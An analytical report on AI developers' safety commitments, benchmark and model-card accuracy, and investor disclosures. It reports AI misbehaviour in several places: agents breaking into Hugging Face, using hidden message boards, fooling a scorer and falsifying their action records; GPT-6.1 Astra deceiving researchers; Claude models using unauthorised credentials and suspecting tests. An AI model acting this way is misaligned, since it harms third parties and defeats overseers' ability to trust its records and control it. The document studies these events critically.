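OpenAI responded in a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, saying that it had committed the computing power to safety work across the company, not to a single team, and that it was still honouring the commitment. But OpenAI's 2023 announcement presented the new team and the 20% pledge together, and described the team's work as additional to existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. If the pledge covers the whole company, OpenAI can count that existing work towards it.

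OpenAI broke the promise, on the more natural reading of the announcement, when it dissolved the team without providing the computing power for the same work elsewhere. The promise is too vague to test on OpenAI's reading, because outsiders don't know what the company counts as safety work. The promise's four-year period ends in July 2027. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much each kind of safety research has used since.

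### Promises to pause

Some safety frameworks make a more demanding promise, to stop work on a model if safeguards are not ready. Anthropic (2023) made it most plainly in the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. Scaling here means making models more capable. At the UK's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic said that if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until safeguards were in place.

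The table compares that pledge with those of three competitors. Each developer has made part of its promise depend on what other companies do.

| Developer | Original promise | How competitors came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | February 2026: promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have contained the risk |
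| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models with "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and develop further only those with "high" risk or lower | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if a model nears a danger threshold before safeguards are ready | February 2025: may make its own adoption of the safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
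| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Same text: a model does not "uniquely" enable what a competitor's model already makes possible |

OpenAI said that before lowering its requirements under the new clause, it would confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It explained the clause and these conditions when it published the new framework, so it revised its promise openly. Google DeepMind also published its change, but worded it as a general caveat that few readers would recognise as a weaker promise. Meta's exception was already in its first framework, so Meta did not withdraw a promise by relying on it.

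Anthropic's change went furthest, because its original promise was the firmest. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What remains of the pause pledge is in an appendix about competitors. Its promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The appendix covers three situations:

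- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk, it will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

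In the appendix, Anthropic does not commit to delaying if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, because the second situation in which it would delay requires all competitors to have contained the risk. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, so a binding promise would matter most there. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, keeps the appendix.

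Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The US government had begun to favour competitiveness over safety rules. No single company could meet the highest security levels, one of which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

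These are real reasons, and Anthropic gave them before it had, by its own account, reached the higher levels. It therefore revised the policy openly, except that the announcement never uses the word "pause", so readers had to compare the two policies or read the press to learn that the pause commitment was gone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by that commitment, citing heightened competition and a lack of regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the new version for giving up hard commitments but wrote that officially breaking them now "is higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

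Anthropic had revised smaller promises less visibly. By May 2025, a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for its fourth safety level before training models that required the third. The policy's change log explicitly records this change, but the summary on Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes only the looser commitment that replaced the promise.

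On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic logged the edit as minor and argued that the relevant dangers did not come mainly from insiders stealing a model. That may be correct, but relaxing the standard days before having to meet it gives people reason to doubt the explanation.

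### Is it useless to pause alone?

The companies argue that a pause by one developer may make the world more dangerous. If Anthropic stopped, its customers could move to competitors with weaker safeguards. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the models it needs for safety research and the standing to influence lawmakers. One company's restraint might reduce its own share of the risk without reducing the total from all developers, which is what matters to society.

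This argument depends on estimates of how quickly competitors would fill the gap and whether the careful company's research and influence remove more risk than its models add. Nobody has measured either, and a company that wants to keep selling has an interest in high estimates of both. Anthropic itself wrote in February 2026 that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

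Critics can reply that Anthropic took competitors into account when it made the promise. It was already competing with OpenAI and Google in 2023, and it wrote in a footnote to that year's policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed an exception for a reckless competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

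A pledge to pause also does little to constrain a developer if it applies only when everyone else pauses. People who relied on Anthropic's pledge, including recruits who chose the company over other developers, could reasonably have believed that it would pause even if it fell behind its competitors.

Anthropic's best answer is that it had expected governments to act by the time the harder safety levels arrived, and they did not. Changed circumstances can justify revising a promise, but Anthropic had not made its 2023 promise conditional on government action. It was therefore asking people who had relied on the promise to bear the consequences of the company's wrong forecast.

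Events later in 2026 gave some evidence of how much a developer loses by pausing alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its testing because it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Anthropic did not pause. Days earlier it had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

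Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. One share price movement proves little, and neither company accepted more than a limited delay. But both paused without waiting for the whole industry, which weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for any company to pause alone.

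Anthropic's November pause resembles what its 2023 policy would have required, but by then the company had withdrawn the unconditional promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic showed that it was willing, but under its own rules outsiders can't count on it to do so again.

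### The Seoul commitments

Governments had obtained a similar promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the framework's thresholds.

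Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all kept the part of the promise that required them to have frameworks by the Paris summit. Meta published its framework a week before the summit.

xAI posted a draft on 10 February, the day the summit opened. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date too, and published the finished framework in August 2025. xAI therefore broke its own three-month promise, and arguably the Seoul one as well, because a draft that covers no existing model is a thin version of what it had agreed to publish.

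Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline to publish a full framework, and still had not published one by mid-2026. Neither had announced that it was withdrawing, so they broke the promise rather than revised it. DeepSeek and Alibaba also had no full framework, but they broke no promise because they had not signed the commitments.

The Seoul promise not to go ahead above a threshold is harder to judge. It had no exception for careless competitors, so the clauses that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later relied on do not fit it well. A developer that released a model above its own threshold because a competitor had done so would break the promise. But the companies set their own thresholds, so a developer could raise its threshold first and then claim to have complied. No signatory is publicly known to have released a model while admitting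 that it was above the threshold.

### Bans on military use

Several developers used to forbid military uses of their technology. These bans appeared mostly in rules for customers, but outsiders also read them as promises about what the developers themselves would take part in.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. OpenAI presented the rewritten policy as clearer and did not say that it lifted a ban. The Intercept reported the removal, and OpenAI explained it only after the change, when reporters asked, saying it wanted to allow national security work that fitted its mission. The new policy still prohibited people from using OpenAI's models to develop weapons or cause injury.

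In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. To calm them, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague published an essay arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. They gave a reason for the new principles but did not say that the old prohibitions had been removed. An employee who had stayed because of the 2018 list would have had to notice that it was missing, so this too is closer to quietly dropping a promise.

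In November 2024, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, whose licence terms otherwise banned military uses. Critics disliked the decision, but Meta made the change openly, telling the public what it was changing and why.

Anthropic has allowed some government intelligence work since 2024 while keeping other limits. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened its contract over its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic kept the bans despite the expense.

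### Promises kept

Broken promises get more news coverage than kept ones, so any count based on that coverage will make developers look less reliable than they are.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October, and observers expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report.

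OpenAI had long said that it would hold back models that failed its safety tests, and in this case it did. But it also set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have applied the same standard to a model it needed more urgently. Giving up this launch was also easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. Still, few companies would invent a story about their next flagship product lying to them, and OpenAI did give up a planned launch. This is fairly strong evidence that its safety tests can stop a release.

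Anthropic has kept several smaller promises that outsiders can check more easily because they came with a date or a trigger. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That month it also set a goal for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. By January 2027, its internal methods were to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own results, but it had published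 the measure in advance, so it could not easily change it afterwards.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted four failures to meet the full letter of its requirements. For example, one set of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. These were minor broken promises, and nobody outside the company would probably have discovered the three-day delay. The admission is good evidence of candour about those four lapses, but it doesn't rule out others.

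## How accurately do developers describe their models?

Customers, researchers and governments learn what a new model can do, and how dangerous it may be, mainly from what its developer publishes. Developers rarely seem to invent scores. In the best-documented disputes, the score was real but misled readers because they did not know how the company had obtained it.

### How a true score can mislead

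Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the most quoted is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups.

Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300, and privately collects 1,000 votes on each. In even contests, chance shifts a rating by about 347/√n points after n votes (one standard deviation), which is 11 points here. The highest of 20 such results lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

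1,300 + 1.87 × 11 ≈ 1,321

The developer publishes the best variant's rating, 1,321, and discards the other 19 results. Every vote was genuine, but a competitor who entered one equally good model would expect only 1,300. Choosing among 5 variants would add about 13 points and choosing among 50 about 25, so most of the gain comes from the first few variants. If the winner then collects 9,000 new votes, its rating should fall to about 1,302, erasing nearly all of the gain.

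When the variants differ in quality, picking the highest-scoring one also finds a better model, which is ordinary product development. Outsiders can't tell how much of the score is due to quality and how much to luck unless they know how many variants the developer tried.

A developer can also let its own model do more work on each question than a competitor's, for example by taking the most common of many answers. In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which Grok 3 beat an OpenAI model on a mathematics exam. The chart included Grok's result from 64 attempts per question but left out the equivalent result for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model scored higher on first attempts. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

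When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's score of 90.0% on a test of general knowledge with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's score drew on 32 sampled answers per question, while GPT-4's used one. Google labelled this difference in small type, and its technical report gave both models' scores under both methods. Gemini scored about three points higher than GPT-4 when both used 32 samples, but about three points lower when both gave one answer.

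### Llama 4 and the Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and announced that one of them, Maverick, had an Arena rating of 1,417, then the second highest. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which a note described as optimised for conversation. This was a different model from the Maverick that people could download, which came 32nd when LMArena, the organisation that runs the Arena, tested it.

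LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge the answers themselves, and tightened its rules. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test questions.

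Meta's claim was a palter (a true but misleading statement) rather than a lie, because Meta disclosed the customisation but most readers would take a rating in a launch announcement to describe the product being launched. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in January 2026 and told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun led a separate research group and was starting his own company, so this is an allegation from someone near the project rather than an admission by Meta.

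Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the Arena had let Meta test 27 private variants in the months before Llama 4. Its researchers, from the AI developer Cohere and several universities, also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. That 17-point gap is about what chance would produce in the example above. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists by Cohere's internal measures, scored 1,097 and 1,059, so a developer that saw both results before choosing would gain 38 points over one that guessed wrong.

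The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models that voters like.

LMArena disputed some of the figures and said that any developer could submit models for private testing. It agreed to work on how it pairs models, but refused to publish private variants' scores, arguing that nobody else could check an unreleased model. That is a fair reason to withhold the scores, but it doesn't explain why LMArena could not publish the number of variants beside each winner's rating. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, but its experiment with identical copies does not depend on anyone's motives.

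### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

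Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set, which Epoch AI was keeping back to check results independently. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that its contract had limited what it could say, but that it should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part" of the deal. According to The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to disclose the partnership from the start.

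OpenAI had agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. One of its researchers said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all". Even if that is true, a promise not to train on a test removes only part of the risk, because a company that can see the test can also use it to choose between versions of a model.

Later results give little sign that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier: 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen and 5 of the 28 that it had. The hidden problems may have been easier, but if OpenAI had trained on the visible ones, its model would probably have done better on those.

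The 25% score for o3 misled customers in another way, because the model they got did not perform at that level. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured it at about 10%, though on a somewhat different set of problems. OpenAI had disclosed in December that the higher score came from letting the model use a great deal of computing power, and its staff explained that the released version was a different one, tuned for speed and everyday use.

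OpenAI handled a larger set of mathematical claims better. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI had withdrawn three of them the day after release because of a sign error. Mathematicians could read every line of the arguments, and many of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have rerun the December 2024 test of o3. Errors in work that outsiders can check are likely to come out, so a company has good reason to correct them fast.

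### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a six-page card 22 days later and a fuller one 12 days after that. Google said the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it had always planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. But anyone could use the model within days of its release, and Google had promised the White House in 2023 to report on all significant new public releases. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its international safety commitments, and Google denied the accusation.

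OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The company was open about this decision, but such a rule lets the developer decide which of its models need a report.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but until the card appeared users had only his word for it. xAI did publish a card with Grok 4.1 that November, and disclosed in it that the new model was dishonest under pressure more often than its predecessor (49% of test cases, up from 43%).

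A safety report can be published on time even if the testing it describes was rushed. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, while one GPT-4 tester had six months. People familiar with the work also said that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. The company replied that those versions were basically identical to the released ones and that automation had made testing faster. Most of the sources were anonymous, but METR wrote under its own name that it had tested o3 for only three weeks and with simple methods. Automation can make a week of tests more thorough than a month used to be, but testers still need time to investigate unexpected results.

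### What the 2026 system cards admit

Some alarming statements in system cards also benefit the company. A developer that calls its model unusually good at hacking is both warning the public and advertising the model. It gains much less by writing that its tests were weak or that the model misbehaved.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed problems with both the company's testing and the model's behavior. Anthropic wrote that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, so a misaligned model might have influenced its own tests. It also reported that the model had sometimes found login credentials and used them without permission. The main concession in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published the same month, was that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached its "high" threshold for hacking but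 could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. Google's February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro stated that the model had passed an early-warning level for hacking but not the danger threshold. That card was a few pages long, compared with about 200 for Anthropic's.

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. According to Help Net Security, the company also disclosed that the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic thereby gave readers a reason to doubt its own 3.1% figure. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute supported the disclosure, reporting that a pre-release version had considered in 96% of cases that it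 might be in an alignment test.

In this small sample, Anthropic admits the most about the limits of its own testing, and Google admits the least. However, a long model card can make a bad result hard to find, and Google may have had fewer bad results to report. DeepSeek published a safety assessment of its R1 model in September 2025, eight months after releasing it, and acknowledged that the model was vulnerable to jailbreaks.

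### Disclosing the Hugging Face break-in

Accidents test a company's candour more than product launches do, because the company has to describe something it did not plan. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and the public learned about it in stages.

| Date | Who | What they disclosed |
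|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system of unknown origin had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also got into four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A detailed account of the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | Agents had been using unapproved message boards since May |
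| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report, with warnings its staff had failed to act on |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the attack. The company admitted that it did not know which model was behind the attack and had not finished checking whether customers' data was affected.

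OpenAI acted quickly once it connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, telling Hugging Face that day and the public the next. But in that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote, "OpenAI’s security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report explained that the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face until its investigators found stolen credentials and the two companies compared findings. The July sentence was therefore true of the activity inside OpenAI but misleading about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, so hasty drafting may explain the wording.

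On 28 July OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that on 19 July a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said this model was distinct from Astra and had different final training. The July statement was narrower than it looked, but it remained accurate because it covered only Hugging Face.

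Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with the seven-bullet-point update OpenAI published alongside it.

OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a bigger alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began that week.

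This disclosure is strong evidence that OpenAI was candid about the sequence of events, because no court or regulator had forced the company to publish it, and it helps anyone arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, as California did when it sued in November. OpenAI said less about why its staff made those decisions. It wrote that the leaders handling the July alert had not known the message board existed or understood its significance, and that it was still reviewing its processes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about decision making and safety culture. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

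### What METR was allowed to see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described the terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.
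- The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes.
- They could not use the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and talk to staff.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except the broad scope and terms of their work.

The agreement's dates excluded the warning in late May and OpenAI's response after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a full investigation should trace an agent's misbehaviour back to its training, which could take weeks or months. The agreement did not cover that either.

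Within those limits, OpenAI was generous with its records. It first provided about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

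METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed because three people could not read so many records in six days. The model that did most of the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected how they drafted and edited the report, but they stood by their conclusions. Any auditor who depends on a company's goodwill to be invited back faces the same pressure, though most don't disclose it in writing.

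Wijk and colleagues' account differed from OpenAI's on motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers days before the attack, having worked it out within hours of setting up the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program, which they mistakenly believed would also check how they had got the answers. Some agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

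This makes the incident more worrying, because people oversee agents through those same records. By late August OpenAI had partly changed its account. It still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver", but further down in the same account it explained that most agents already had the right answer and were trying to satisfy the scorer. Its list of four kinds of misbehaviour behind the incident did not include concealment. OpenAI may have believed its first explanation when it was published, since the investigation had only begun, but in August it did not tell readers that the explanation had changed.

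Before the incident, OpenAI had argued in a post on external testing that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". In September, Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then dismissed two researchers who had worked with METR on the investigation. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

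Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, on models in training and models that staff already use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo can tell readers when it found no problem and when it was not allowed to look.

### Incidents at other developers

No other developer has published an account of an accident on this scale, though Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards. Anthropic's closest case involved misuse. In November 2025 it disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, two months after it detected the campaign. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands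 of requests in total, often several per second, and noted the correction on the page.

xAI explained within about a day why Grok had started inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers in May 2025. It blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions, so users could check for later changes, but it did not say who had made this one. DeepSeek closed a database that was exposing users' chats soon after the security firm Wiz alerted it in January 2025. Wiz, not DeepSeek, told the public.

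## What are investors and business partners told?

An investor about to commit a billion dollars can ask to see a developer's accounts, while users have to rely on a system card. Whether a private company shares its accounts depends largely on what the investor can negotiate.

### Private and listed companies

US law lets a company sell shares to wealthy people and institutions without registering the sale with the SEC. A company that does this does not have to publish its accounts or disclose its executives' dealings with it. Large investors usually negotiate for regular financial statements, while an employee with a few units may get much less. A private company can withhold a lot of information, but securities fraud law still bars it from lying or telling half-truths to sell its shares.

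To list on a stock market, a company has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The statement must include audited accounts, the main risks, important contracts, and deals with the company's own executives and large shareholders. A company can start with a confidential draft, but it must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins marketing the shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. After listing, the company reports every quarter.

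SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI submitted a confidential draft IPO filing in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It has since delayed its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026). The public therefore still learns about OpenAI's finances mostly from leaks.

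Anthropic's filing to go public gave outsiders a very different picture of its finances from an earlier profit figure. The company had reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, excluding the cost of paying staff in shares. Its S-1 disclosed a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first half of the year on revenue of $16.29 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Both figures can be right, because they cover different periods and a net loss can include large accounting charges that an operating profit leaves out.

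The October filing still had gaps. Anthropic left its total commitments for computing power blank, and some readers accused it of hiding its third-quarter results. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the company could not realistically have prepared full statements in the 26 days since the quarter ended.

### Two ways to count the same sale

AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A developer that sells $5 million of services in September can report annualised revenue of $60 million, even if it earned much less over the past year and loses customers in October.

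The figure also depends on how the developer counts sales through partners. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $30 to the developer. Under gross counting, the developer reports revenue of $100 and an expense of $70. Under net counting, it reports revenue of $30 and the same profit.

Now suppose the developer also sells directly to customers. In one month it sells $50 million itself, and partners sell $100 million on the same terms. Its annualised revenue is $1.8 billion gross or $960 million net.

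Accounting rules limit a company's choice between reporting gross and net revenue. A company reports gross revenue if it is the principal in the sale, which roughly means that it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, and net revenue if it is only an agent. But two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

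### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was close to $50 billion.

| Figure | Who issued it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about $70 billion | News outlets, from information that investors had received | Gross, according to unnamed sources |
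| OpenAI, close to $50 billion | OpenAI, in a presentation to investors | Net |
| Anthropic, $65 billion in July | Anthropic | Gross |

Accounts differ on who produced the higher figure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) says OpenAI itself had "indicated" it, while Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) attributes it to a miscalculation by investors. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, cites sources who described it as an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Mills also notes that both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules.

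The explanation is plausible, but moving from gross to net cut OpenAI's figure by a large amount, 29%. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the same change would cut Anthropic's by only 6–10%, to roughly $60 billion. To explain the difference, OpenAI's partners would have to keep much more of what they sell than Anthropic's do, or account for a much larger share of total sales. If they passed on to OpenAI $30 of every $100, as in the invented example, they would need annualised sales of about $29 billion, alongside $41 billion that OpenAI sold directly. Nobody has published the real calculation.

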